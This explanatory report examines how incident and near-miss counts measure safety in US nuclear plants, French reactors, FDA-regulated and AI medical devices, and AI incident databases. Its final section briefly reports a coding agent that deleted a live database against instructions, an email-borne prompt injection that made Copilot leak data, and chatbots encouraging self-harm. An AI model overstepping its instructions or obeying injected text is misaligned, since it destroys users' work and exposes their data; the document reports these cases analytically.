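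*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes one such calculation, for the Waterford plant in Louisiana. On 21 March 2024 a main transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire also damaged a second transformer, which would have supplied grid power to one set of safety equipment, so a diesel generator powered that equipment instead. Meanwhile, too much water flowed into the steam generators. This cooled the reactor system until its pressure fell low enough to trigger the signal for emergency water injection. Operators reduced the flow by hand, and the pressure recovered before the pumps injected any water.

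The NRC has a computer model of each plant, with estimated failure probabilities for its equipment and operators. For Waterford, the analysts treated the shutdown and the loss of the second transformer as certain because both had happened. In this kind of analysis, equipment that worked on the day generally keeps its usual failure probability. The diesel generator started, for example, but it might not have on another day.

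The model contains the combinations of further failures that would leave the core without cooling. Multiplying the probabilities within each combination, and adding up the results, gives the conditional core damage probability:

P(core damage | event) = Σ P(all further failures in combination i | event)

Suppose one combination requires the diesel to fail (1 chance in 20), the remaining safety equipment to fail (1 in 200) and the operators to run out of time to restore cooling (1 in 50). If these events are independent, the combination adds 1 in 200,000, or 5 in a million, to the total. These numbers are invented, but the actual total for Waterford was similar, at 6 in a million.

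The analysts then compared this total with a threshold. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the threshold for an event that disturbs a running reactor is the higher of one in a million and the plant's own figure for a reference event. The reference event is a loss of the normal water supply and steam condenser that operators cannot reverse. Waterford's figure for it is 18 in a million, and the fire's total was lower, so the fire did not count as a precursor. Four months later, one of the reactors at the South Texas Project lost its grid power. That event scored only 4 in a million, but it counted as a precursor because the threshold there is lower.

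Sometimes safety equipment is out of order but nothing happens that would require it. In these cases the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted:

increase ≈ (yearly risk with the fault − normal yearly risk) × years the fault lasted

In October 2024 a diesel generator at Waterford failed a 24-hour test, and the NRC treated the fault as having lasted 94 days. If the normal risk of core damage were 10 in a million per year, and 50 in a million without that diesel, the fault would have added 40 × 94/365, or about 10 in a million, to the risk. The threshold for faults like this is one in a million at every plant, and the NRC preliminarily found that the actual increase at Waterford exceeded it.

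### Seventy-four precursors in ten years

US plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. NRC staff dismissed 141 of them at the first screening and found nine precursors among the rest. An inspection added a tenth, the Waterford diesel. One faulty diesel generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania accounts for two of the ten, because the programme counts each affected reactor separately.

Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Their rate showed no significant trend within that decade. Precursors at boiling-water reactors, one of the two types in the United States, declined, with a p-value of 0.05. But the NRC tested nine groups of precursors, and nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. Precursors involving diesel generators became more common, with 16 in three years, matching the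 highest three-year total on record.

Hunter infers from the lack of a significant increase that the NRC's oversight remains effective. But the trend would be just as flat if oversight had no effect and nothing else had changed. There are also too few precursors to show that the risk stayed level. If the 74 precursors had split evenly between the first five years and the last five, the 95% interval for the change in the underlying rate would run from a 37% fall to a 58% rise.

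The NRC reports serious events to Congress under a stricter definition, "abnormal occurrence". It reported that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria.

### Do near misses and accidents move together?

A standard that reduces near misses will reduce accidents only to the extent that the two share causes. There is good reason to expect some overlap, because reactors have several layers of protection, and a meltdown usually requires several things to go wrong at once. Each of these happens alone much more often than they all happen together. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe*, argue on these grounds that preventing minor events makes major accidents less likely. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* also observes that incidents often reveal conditions that can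 lead to something worse.

Some safety managers go further and assume a fixed ratio between minor and major accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, published a famous estimate that industry has 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody for every major injury. If the ratio were fixed, halving the minor accidents would halve the major ones. Critics object that the ratio depends on the hazard, since people often trip without serious harm but seldom survive an explosion unhurt. The Ontario workplace study is also evidence against a fixed ratio, since certification was associated with fewer lost-time injuries but not with fewer minor ones.

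The NRC doesn't need a fixed ratio because it gives each event its own probability. Researchers who only count precursors lose this advantage. Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of grid power, made up about 65% of the total calculated risk. A standard that prevented only those two would have removed most of that risk but reduced the number of precursors by less than 3%.

The calculated probability can also hide mistakes that did little harm by luck. In May 2024 an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee closed the wrong valve while the matching equipment on the other side of the plant was out for maintenance. This disabled both halves of an emergency cooling system. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, so the added risk was tiny and the event didn't count as a precursor. Researchers studying a standard meant to prevent operator errors should still count errors like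 this, however briefly they last.

Some causes of accidents rarely appear among near misses. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl began with problems inside the plant, which human error made worse, but Fukushima began with an earthquake and a tsunami. Natural phenomena, most often hurricanes and high winds, caused only five of the 74 American precursors. Better maintenance could reduce precursors for decades and still leave a plant unprotected from a wave higher than its sea wall. Requiring a higher wall might prevent a meltdown without changing the number of precursors.

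### When the standard is part of the model

Precursor probabilities have another weakness as a test of standards, because a standard can change the model used to calculate them. Suppose a new standard requires every plant to add a diesel generator, and the NRC's analysts model it with a 1 in 20 chance of failure. In the invented example above, core damage would now require the new diesel to fail too, so the calculated probability would drop from 5 in a million to 0.25 in a million. The same fire would seem 20 times less dangerous even if the plants had installed the new diesels so badly that none would start, because the analysts had assumed that the standard works.

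Routine tests would soon expose diesels as bad as that, and the analysts could correct their estimate. But it is much harder to test whether operators would cope with a rare emergency, or whether one flood would disable every diesel at once, so those estimates depend more on judgement.

The threshold also comes from the model. If a standard improves a plant's defences against the reference event, the threshold falls, and events that used to be below it may start to count as precursors. At a threshold of 4 in a million, the Waterford fire would have been a precursor. A researcher who compared the number of precursors at plants with and without the standard might then conclude that the standard had made plants more dangerous.

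Accidents also cannot show whether the calculated probabilities are right. If they are, about one in 10,000 events with a 1 in 10,000 probability of leading to core damage should do so. In ten years, the United States has had only two events with a probability that high.

### After Three Mile Island

Researchers can avoid the model by counting events directly, such as fires or unplanned shutdowns. The years after Three Mile Island seem a natural period to study for the effect of stricter standards. According to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), the accident led the NRC to put safety at existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones and to hold plants to stricter operating standards. Plant owners complained that the prescriptive rules distracted them from more significant safety problems.

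In 1979 American utilities also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects their plants. Wolak and Taylor, who looked to nuclear power for lessons on regulating banks, say that INPO monitors plants comprehensively and gives them strong incentives to reduce risk. They consider it one reason for the industry's relative success.

That may be right, but event records can't easily separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. Both covered every American plant from about the same time, while utilities were also redesigning control rooms and improving training. The NRC also began requiring more detailed reports of abnormal events, so the number of recorded events could have risen even as plants became safer. The absence of another American meltdown since 1979 is also weak evidence. The country has accumulated roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then, and even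 at the world's average accident rate, the chance of no meltdown in that time would be about half.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares American reactors with one another. In the 1970s environmental campaigners and local politicians fought many proposed plants, and some reactors went through much longer licensing reviews than others. Those with longer reviews later had lower rates of reportable events. This comparison tests regulatory scrutiny more than any particular standard. Selection effects could also bias it, since reactors with longer reviews may have differed in design or ownership, as could differences in how readily plants reported events.

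### Half the reactors change hands

Plant sales allowed a better comparison. When American states restructured their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money, while others expected better management. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare changes at the sold reactors with changes at the others, and found that safety improved after the sales.

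In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) describes measures that included fires, workers' radiation exposure, serious NRC enforcement action, and events that disturb a running reactor, such as unplanned shutdowns. The estimates were noisy, as expected for uncommon events.

Using several measures matters because owners have a stronger financial incentive to improve some than others. An independent company earns nothing from a reactor that isn't running, so it has a strong reason to prevent unplanned shutdowns, but it might do so without taking better care of emergency equipment that hardly ever runs. Fires and radiation exposure are less directly tied to revenue, so reductions in them are stronger evidence that the plants became safer in general.

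If utilities tended to sell badly run plants, those plants may have had more room to improve under any owner. Still, the study is good evidence that the sales did not make reactors more dangerous. It tests the effects of ownership and the profit motive rather than those of a safety standard, because the NRC's rules applied to both groups throughout.

### Safety or willingness to report

French nuclear plants have to report any event that meets the national regulator's criteria. But ASN, the regulator until 2025, warned that the number of reported events depends on how well plants comply with this rule, so the trend doesn't show whether plants are becoming safer. Changes in how likely events are to be reported affect other industries' records too, but some nuclear events are almost impossible to hide.

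Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, set out the problem as a product:

reports = E × ρ × z,

where E is the number of events that really happen, ρ is the share that the plant notices and z is the share of those that it reports. If 20 events happen, the plant notices 80% of them and it reports 75% of those, the regulator receives 12 reports. A rise to 13 could mean that the plant has become more dangerous or that its managers have become more honest.

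For an automatic shutdown, both ρ and z are 1, because the grid operator can see that the reactor has stopped producing electricity. Bizet and colleagues treat unplanned use of a reactor's emergency safeguard systems the same way, because inspectors check for these events with particular care. If total reports rise while the events that plants always record stay level, the likely reason is better reporting.

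Bizet and colleagues used this method to study the local commissions that monitor French plants. Some areas set up commissions after a partial meltdown at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux, which is not on the World Nuclear Association's list of three accidents. A 2006 law made commissions compulsory. They question plant managers, inform residents and sometimes hire independent experts, but they can't enforce anything. Their annual budgets ranged from €4,000 to €198,000. The sample covers 234 reactor-years from 50 reactors between 2008 and 2015.

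A simple comparison of budgets and events could mislead, because councils may give a commission more money when they are worried about the local plant. Bizet and colleagues therefore used only the budget differences they could trace to errors in the councils' revenue forecasts two years earlier. A council that collects more money than it expected tends to give its commission more, for reasons that should have nothing to do with the reactor. The table shows results from the versions of the analysis that compare each reactor with itself over time.

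| Outcome | Average per reactor per year | Effect of an extra €1,000 for the commission |
|---|---|---|
| All reported events | 12.9 | +0.13 |
| Automatic shutdowns | 0.81 | No significant change |
| Unplanned use of safeguard systems | 0.21 | −0.028 |
| Output lost to longer maintenance than planned | 4.8% | No significant change |
| Output lost to unexpected stops | 3.3% | No significant change |

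An extra €1,000 raised the number of reports by about 1%, but shutdowns and reliability didn't clearly change. Bizet and colleagues conclude that monitoring led managers to report more of what happened, but not to run the plants more safely. A researcher who had only the total number of reports would have concluded that the commissions made reactors more dangerous.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In this version, the increase in reports is statistically significant only at the 10% level, though simpler versions gave a smaller increase that was significant at 5%. The fall in the use of safeguard systems is 13% of the average, though Bizet and colleagues call it small. Taken literally, it means that another €7,500 a year would eliminate these events. That is hard to believe, so the estimate deserves little weight.

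Monitoring may have a larger effect when the monitors have legal powers. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen compared all American nuclear plants by their distance from the NRC's regional offices. Plants farther away had more safety incidents and less emergency training, even though NRC inspectors are based at every plant. Distance isn't random, so these plants may differ in other ways. But if they also report less, the true difference in incidents is larger than the recorded one.

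Counts of events that plants always record, such as automatic shutdowns, are also limited as a measure of safety. In their study of ageing at all 58 French reactors from 1997 to 2015, Bizet and colleagues estimate that automatic shutdowns fell by about 42% with each decade of operation, while all reported events rose by about 20%. Older plants may report a larger share of their events. Operators' growing experience may also reduce shutdowns while ageing parts cause more minor faults. In that case, even a perfect count of shutdowns would be a poor guide to a reactor's other problems, and a worse one to its chance of a meltdown.

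## Medical devices: when the count depends on who reports

Researchers can check French nuclear plants' reports against automatic shutdowns, which a plant can't hide from the grid operator. Few medical devices fail so visibly. If a pump delivers too little of a drug, the patient's doctor may blame the illness, and the manufacturer may never hear about it.

The number of events in a record is

recorded events = true rate × exposure × reporting probability.

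Suppose hospitals use a type of drug pump 100,000 times a year. The manufacturers then adopt a standard that halves the harm and makes problems easier to report, so the probability that a problem is reported triples.

| | Uses | Injuries per 1,000 uses | Injuries | Share reported | Recorded injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the standard | 100,000 | 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| After the standard | 100,000 | 1 | 100 | 30% | 30 |

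The standard halves injuries, preventing 100 a year, but the share of injuries reported triples, so the recorded number rises by 50% (½ × 3 = 1.5). Dividing by the number of uses doesn't correct this, because that number hasn't changed. Conversely, a standard that prevented no injuries would appear to halve them if it made the reporting form so long that half the staff gave up on it.

### How a report reaches the FDA

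Medical device manufacturers must tell the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, but only five if they have to act quickly to protect the public from substantial harm, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025).

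Hospitals have to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but they generally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Before the FDA learns of an injury in a hospital, somebody usually has to notice the harm, suspect the device and tell the manufacturer, which then has to decide that the event is reportable. If each of the four steps happened half the time, only about 6% of injuries would be reported to the FDA.

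The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. The agency's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using them to calculate the rate of adverse events, track it over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, reports contain errors, and often nobody has verified that the device caused the harm. The FDA also lacks information on how often people use each device. Testing a safety standard would require the comparisons that the FDA warns against.

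The FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists 446,880 device records for 2011 and 2,888,001 for 2025, more than six times as many. Between 2022 and 2023 the number fell by a fifth. Devices probably did not become six times as dangerous in 14 years, or a fifth safer in one. The FDA says the number of events can change because doctors use a technology more, a firm changes its reporting process or the media cover a problem. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the database will contain four event records.

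Changes in the FDA's own rules also affect the count. From 1997, it let some manufacturers report well-known problems in quarterly spreadsheets, which produced more than six million records outside MAUDE. The FDA formally ended that programme in June 2019. But *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in the medical journal *The BMJ* which found that the agency had continued to allow summary reports through exemptions it never made public. In 11% of these reports, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. That is small next to the FDA's total of over two million reports a year, but it could easily distort a comparison between two devices.

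In 2026 the FDA announced that a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, would replace MAUDE by the end of May. The new platform should make reports easier to search, but it will still lack events that nobody reported.

### Late reports and missing ones

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. It compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report.

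| Time taken to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports were therefore demonstrably late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives a figure of over 1.2 million late reports, but this seems to include reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time.

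Late reporting can make a new standard look better than it is. If researchers count events a few months after the standard takes effect, nearly all the reports about the old devices will have arrived, but many about the new ones will not have. Among reports with usable dates, manufacturers filed 22.4% of those about high-risk devices late, compared with 6.9% of those about low-risk devices. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of all late reports, so a comparison of two firms' recent records might mostly show which one files faster.

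Researchers can deal with much of this by waiting a year or two before they count. Waiting doesn't help with events that nobody reports, and there is little evidence on how many of these there are. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device (95% interval 35% to 56%), but only 17% had ever reported one (12% to 24%).

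Dividing 17 by 45 suggests that fewer than four in ten of those who had seen an event had ever reported one. The probability that a given event is reported could be much lower, because a nurse who saw ten events and reported one counts as having reported. The two percentages also come from partly different sets of surveys, whose results varied widely. They are good evidence that under-reporting is common, but researchers can't use them to work out what to multiply the FDA's figures by.

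### Counting recalls instead

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product that breaks the FDA's rules, often because it could hurt someone. Recalls have some advantages over injury reports. The FDA lists the products and the reasons, and a manufacturer can recall a dangerous product before it hurts anybody.

Recalls also reveal faults that don't appear in the injury reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 devices containing AI and found that manufacturers had recalled 43. For 29 of the 43, the researchers found no matching report in MAUDE, though they searched by name and may have missed some.

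But recalls depend on human decisions too:

recalls = faulty products × chance that someone finds the fault × chance of a recall once someone has found it.

A standard that made manufacturers investigate complaints more carefully would probably raise the chance of finding a fault. Recalls could then increase even if the standard also reduced the number of faulty products.

Researchers also have to choose what to count. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices. They counted each recall once for every device it covered. They could not include software updates that fixed a problem without a formal recall, so a company that corrects its software this way can have a better record than one that makes the same correction through a formal recall.

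### Two routes to the market

Most devices that need the FDA's permission reach the market by one of two routes. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is similar enough to one already on sale, usually without testing it on patients. Premarket approval is mainly for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, and requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective. If stricter checks prevent failures, devices with premarket approval should have fewer recalls than similar devices cleared through 510(k).

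*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman and colleagues, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a risk of serious harm or death. Devices cleared through 510(k) accounted for 71% of them, and devices with premarket approval for 19%. Ren and colleagues cite a later study by Dubin and colleagues (2021), which also found that most recalls of high-risk devices involved the 510(k) route.

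These figures are shares of all recalls, so they don't show which kind of device is more likely to be recalled. Far more devices come through 510(k) than through premarket approval. If the split were 95 to five, dividing each share of recalls by the share of devices would give 71/95 ≈ 0.75 for 510(k) and 19/5 = 3.8 for premarket approval. Devices with premarket approval would then have about five times as many serious recalls per device.

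Recent figures show the same pattern. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious recalls. Only 6.3% of the AI devices that Lee and colleagues studied, nearly all of which came through 510(k), had a recall of any kind.

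A device's risk class affects both its regulatory route and how much harm a fault can do. A fault in a pacemaker can kill the patient, and replacing the device means another operation. The same kind of fault in a thermometer would rarely lead to a serious recall. Because risk class is a confounder, this comparison doesn't show that premarket approval makes devices more dangerous, and it could hide a large benefit from the stricter checks.

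Matching isn't much help, because under the law nearly all pacemakers go through one route and nearly all thermometers go through another. Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by studying only 510(k) submissions and examining which of their features were associated with later recalls. Researchers could also use difference-in-differences to study a type of device that the FDA had moved from one route to the other.

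Besides risk class, comparisons need to allow for whether a device includes hardware. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of AI devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. Hardware can overheat or break, so it adds ways to fail that are unrelated to the AI. If one standard mostly covered standalone software and another mostly covered machines, the software standard could seem nearly six times better even if neither had any effect.

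### The software standard IEC 62304

IEC 62304 sets out how manufacturers should develop and maintain medical device software. Like DO-178C, it is mostly about process, and its requirements become more demanding from class A to class C as the possible harm increases. A simple test of the standard is whether manufacturers that follow it have fewer recalls due to software faults than similar manufacturers that do not.

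Neither of the two main studies of AI device recalls made that comparison. Lee and colleagues looked at clinical validation, type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. Ren and colleagues considered more than 30 characteristics, but not conformance with IEC 62304. They might have found little about conformance in the FDA's public summaries anyway. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 6.1% of AI devices had any safety risks reported, and that this reporting did not follow international safety standards.

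A researcher with access to manufacturers' files could use Evans's method for British trains. IEC 62304 should reduce recalls due to software but not those due to cracked casings or contaminated packaging, so those other recalls could serve as a comparison group. But it would be hard to find manufacturers that did not follow the standard, because regulators accept conformance as evidence of good software development.

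### Early recalls of AI devices

AI devices fall under the same FDA rules as other devices. Many analyse medical images, for example to flag a possible tumour. Lee and colleagues found that 43.4% of AI device recalls happened within a year of clearance, which they describe as about double the figure for all 510(k) devices.

This is partly because most AI devices are new. A device that reached the market in 2023 could not have had a fifth-year recall by November 2024, when Lee and colleagues collected their data. Their estimates of the time to first recall allow for this and still show that recalls were more common early on. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in the first year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two after that, so the risk per year fell from 3.4% to about 1.6% and then 0.9%.

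Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products sooner. But publicly traded companies probably sell more units, which gives doctors and patients more chances to find a fault. The study has no figures on use, so we can't separate these explanations.

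The evidence on validation looks weaker in the later study. In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After accounting for other characteristics, their statistical model predicts that a typical radiology device combining software and hardware, with no reported problems, has a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one. Devices with no information on whether a study was done had a recall risk 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

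The gap may be smaller for reasons other than confounding. The model accounts for whether a device combines software with hardware, which is an improvement on Lee and colleagues' analysis. But it also adjusts for problems that people had reported about each device. If a lack of testing lets faults through, and those faults lead first to reports and then to recalls, adjusting for the reports removes part of the effect that the researchers were looking for. The model also shrinks weak effects towards zero, to avoid false alarms when there are only 43 recalled devices. The true effect of validation may well lie between the two studies' estimates.

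Trials could provide better evidence, but very few exist. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the AI devices cleared by December 2025. Only three devices had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission.

### Wrong answers that nobody reports

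Babic and colleagues found only 943 reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices. The reports were heavily concentrated in a few types of product. Two of these, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but this doesn't fit their own table, in which the four largest product types add up to 82%.

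The manufacturers of these products may simply be more diligent about reporting, as Babic and colleagues point out, so we can't conclude that the products are the most dangerous. Some of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. The only two deaths in the data involved users of that monitor, and neither report attributed the death to the device. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could easily kill someone.

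All 943 reports also lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked its date. Without a date, a researcher can't tell whether the event happened before or after a manufacturer adopted a standard.

Reports about standalone software are rarer still. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 among 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019. Perhaps such software seldom causes harm, but people may also fail to recognise the harm when it does. A broken pump stops or sets off an alarm, whereas a program that misses a tumour produces a normal-looking result. If someone finds the tumour a year later, they may assume it was too small to see earlier.

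Some errors can't be identified from a single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. This might not be an error, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the program gives the same 80% estimate to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. A doctor who sees only one or two of those patients would have no reason to file a report.

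A program can also get worse without any change to its code, because the patients change. One trained on younger men with obesity may do badly with older, thinner men. A program may also work well on average but poorly for one ethnic group. And if a program is useless, doctors may ignore it without complaining. People probably report almost none of these problems, so a standard could eliminate them without changing the number of reports.

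Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in how their AI devices perform and where hospitals use them. An editorial published with the study of late reports called for active surveillance, in which researchers look for harm in the data from routine care instead of waiting for reports. For example, a hospital could compare each result from a cancer-detection program with the patient's diagnosis a year later. It could then count both the errors and the scans, even if nobody had complained. It would still miss some errors, because a patient with an undetected tumour might have moved to another hospital by then.

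## What AI incident records contain and what they leave out

Makers of AI medical devices have a regulator to report to. For most other AI systems, the main record of incidents is a handful of public databases that researchers and volunteers have compiled largely from news stories. A few laws now require developers to report the most serious incidents, and some companies have begun to publish their own incident accounts.

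### Four databases and what they count

The table compares four of the databases. The definitions for the first three come from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

| Database | What it counts | Events without harm | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Near harm only | News stories and other public reports, which anyone can submit |
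| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Listed separately, as "hazards" | News stories, grouped by event |
| AIAAIC Repository | Sudden public events involving AI, algorithms or automation that cause or could cause harm, plus controversies | Yes | Public sources and submissions, which editors sort by hand |
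| Agent Incident Registry | Failures and demonstrated weaknesses of AI agents and similar systems | Yes, most entries | 17 kinds of source, including other databases, security advisories and court records |

Suppose a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, but the patient checks with a pharmacist and doesn't take it. The AI Incident Database could list this near harm as an incident, while the OECD's AI monitor would list it as a hazard.

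The number of incidents counted depends heavily on the database. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the first three databases, removed duplicates and dropped the OECD entries that involved no harm. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, of which 6,129, more than two-thirds, appeared only in the OECD monitor. The paper also compared 1,901 of the incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

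The Agent Incident Registry is narrower, covering AI agents and some other autonomous machines. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) report finding 602 candidate events, merging duplicates and keeping 487. Each entry needs a source and a supporting quotation. A hacking campaign counts as one entry, however many victims it had.

Each of these entries counts once, whether it describes harm or only the possibility of harm. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer.

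Of the 487 entries, 184, or 38%, involved real harm. That figure mostly reflects how the events became public. Researchers' demonstrations and warnings to manufacturers account for 285 entries, and only five of those involved harm. The other 202 were attacks or spontaneous failures, and 179 of those involved harm. If researchers published 200 more harmless demonstrations, the share would drop to 27% without any agent becoming safer. Kumar and colleagues write that "no count in this paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy". They can't estimate how well safeguards work partly because hardly anyone publishes a report when a safeguard holds.

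### From 149 incidents to 362

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites these figures and interprets the increase as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety.

The count alone can't support that conclusion because, as with medical devices, the number of recorded incidents depends on the true rate, the exposure and the probability that an incident is reported. Each row of this table describes a change that would raise the number of recorded incidents from 149 to about 362.

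| What changed between 2023 and 2025 | Use of AI | Share of incidents recorded | True incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI became more dangerous | Same | Same | 2.4 times as many |
| People used it more | 2.4 times as much | Same | Same |
| Journalists paid more attention | Same | 2.4 times as high | Same |
| Use grew fast and attention faded | 20 times as much | Half as high | 76% fewer |

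*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the OECD monitor, whose monthly counts have also been rising. It adds that databases built from news stories contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms.

The number of entries can also be a poor guide to the number of people harmed. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. They estimated that those 12 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 were composite accounts, including one based on a statement from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, about its users. These three probably account for nearly all of the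 estimated cases. The number of entries rose sixfold while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold, and much of the rise in cases may have come from one company publishing a figure.

### Incidents per unit of use

A team of insurers and AI researchers has tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, combined four measures of incidents involving generative and other advanced AI:

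- entries in the AI Incident Database
- lawsuits
- OpenAI's figures on content moderation and reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and the same kind of reports (Anthropic makes the AI model Claude)

To measure usage, they combined the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text that AI models processed, and business spending on AI models, which they counted twice. They set each measure to 1 in 2023 where they had data for that year, then averaged each group.

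By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio was

3.77 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 0.20,

so recorded incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80% in two years. When they left out any one measure, the ratio for 2025 ranged from 0.11 to 0.31. They also tried leaving out two measures at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variations overall. The exception left out both the database and the lawsuits, so the incident index relied on the companies' own figures, many of which are missing for 2023.

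These checks show that no single measure produced the result, but they protect less against a bias that several measures share. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database is growing, because failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. A lawyer who cited court cases invented by a chatbot made headlines in 2023, but few newspapers would cover later incidents of the same kind. If the share of incidents that reach the database fell by 80%, the recorded rate would also fall by 80%, even if the true rate stayed the same.

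Trout and colleagues list many other problems:

- The companies' figures rise when the companies get better at detecting misuse, and they include harm that the companies prevented.
- The number of lawsuits depends on the legal market as well as on harm.
- The amount of text processed overstates growth in use, because newer models generate long chains of reasoning and Google runs AI on every search.
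- Most of the usage data concern consumers, although the report is mainly about businesses that use agents.
- Three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend statistically.

The incident index also combines very different things. Its lawsuits include copyright disputes, which have little to do with how often a chatbot goes wrong. The only comparison within one company showed a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%.

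The index still helps keep readers from mistaking a rising incident count for proof that AI is becoming more dangerous per use. Trout and colleagues claim only that usage is growing much faster than incidents, which seems right for recorded incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a more careful method. A researcher first defines a narrow question, such as how many conversations of a certain kind go wrong each year, then estimates how harm and exposure have each changed. If the database captures the same share of cases in both years, that share cancels out:

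(share × harm in 2025) ÷ (share × harm in 2024) = harm in 2025 ÷ harm in 2024.

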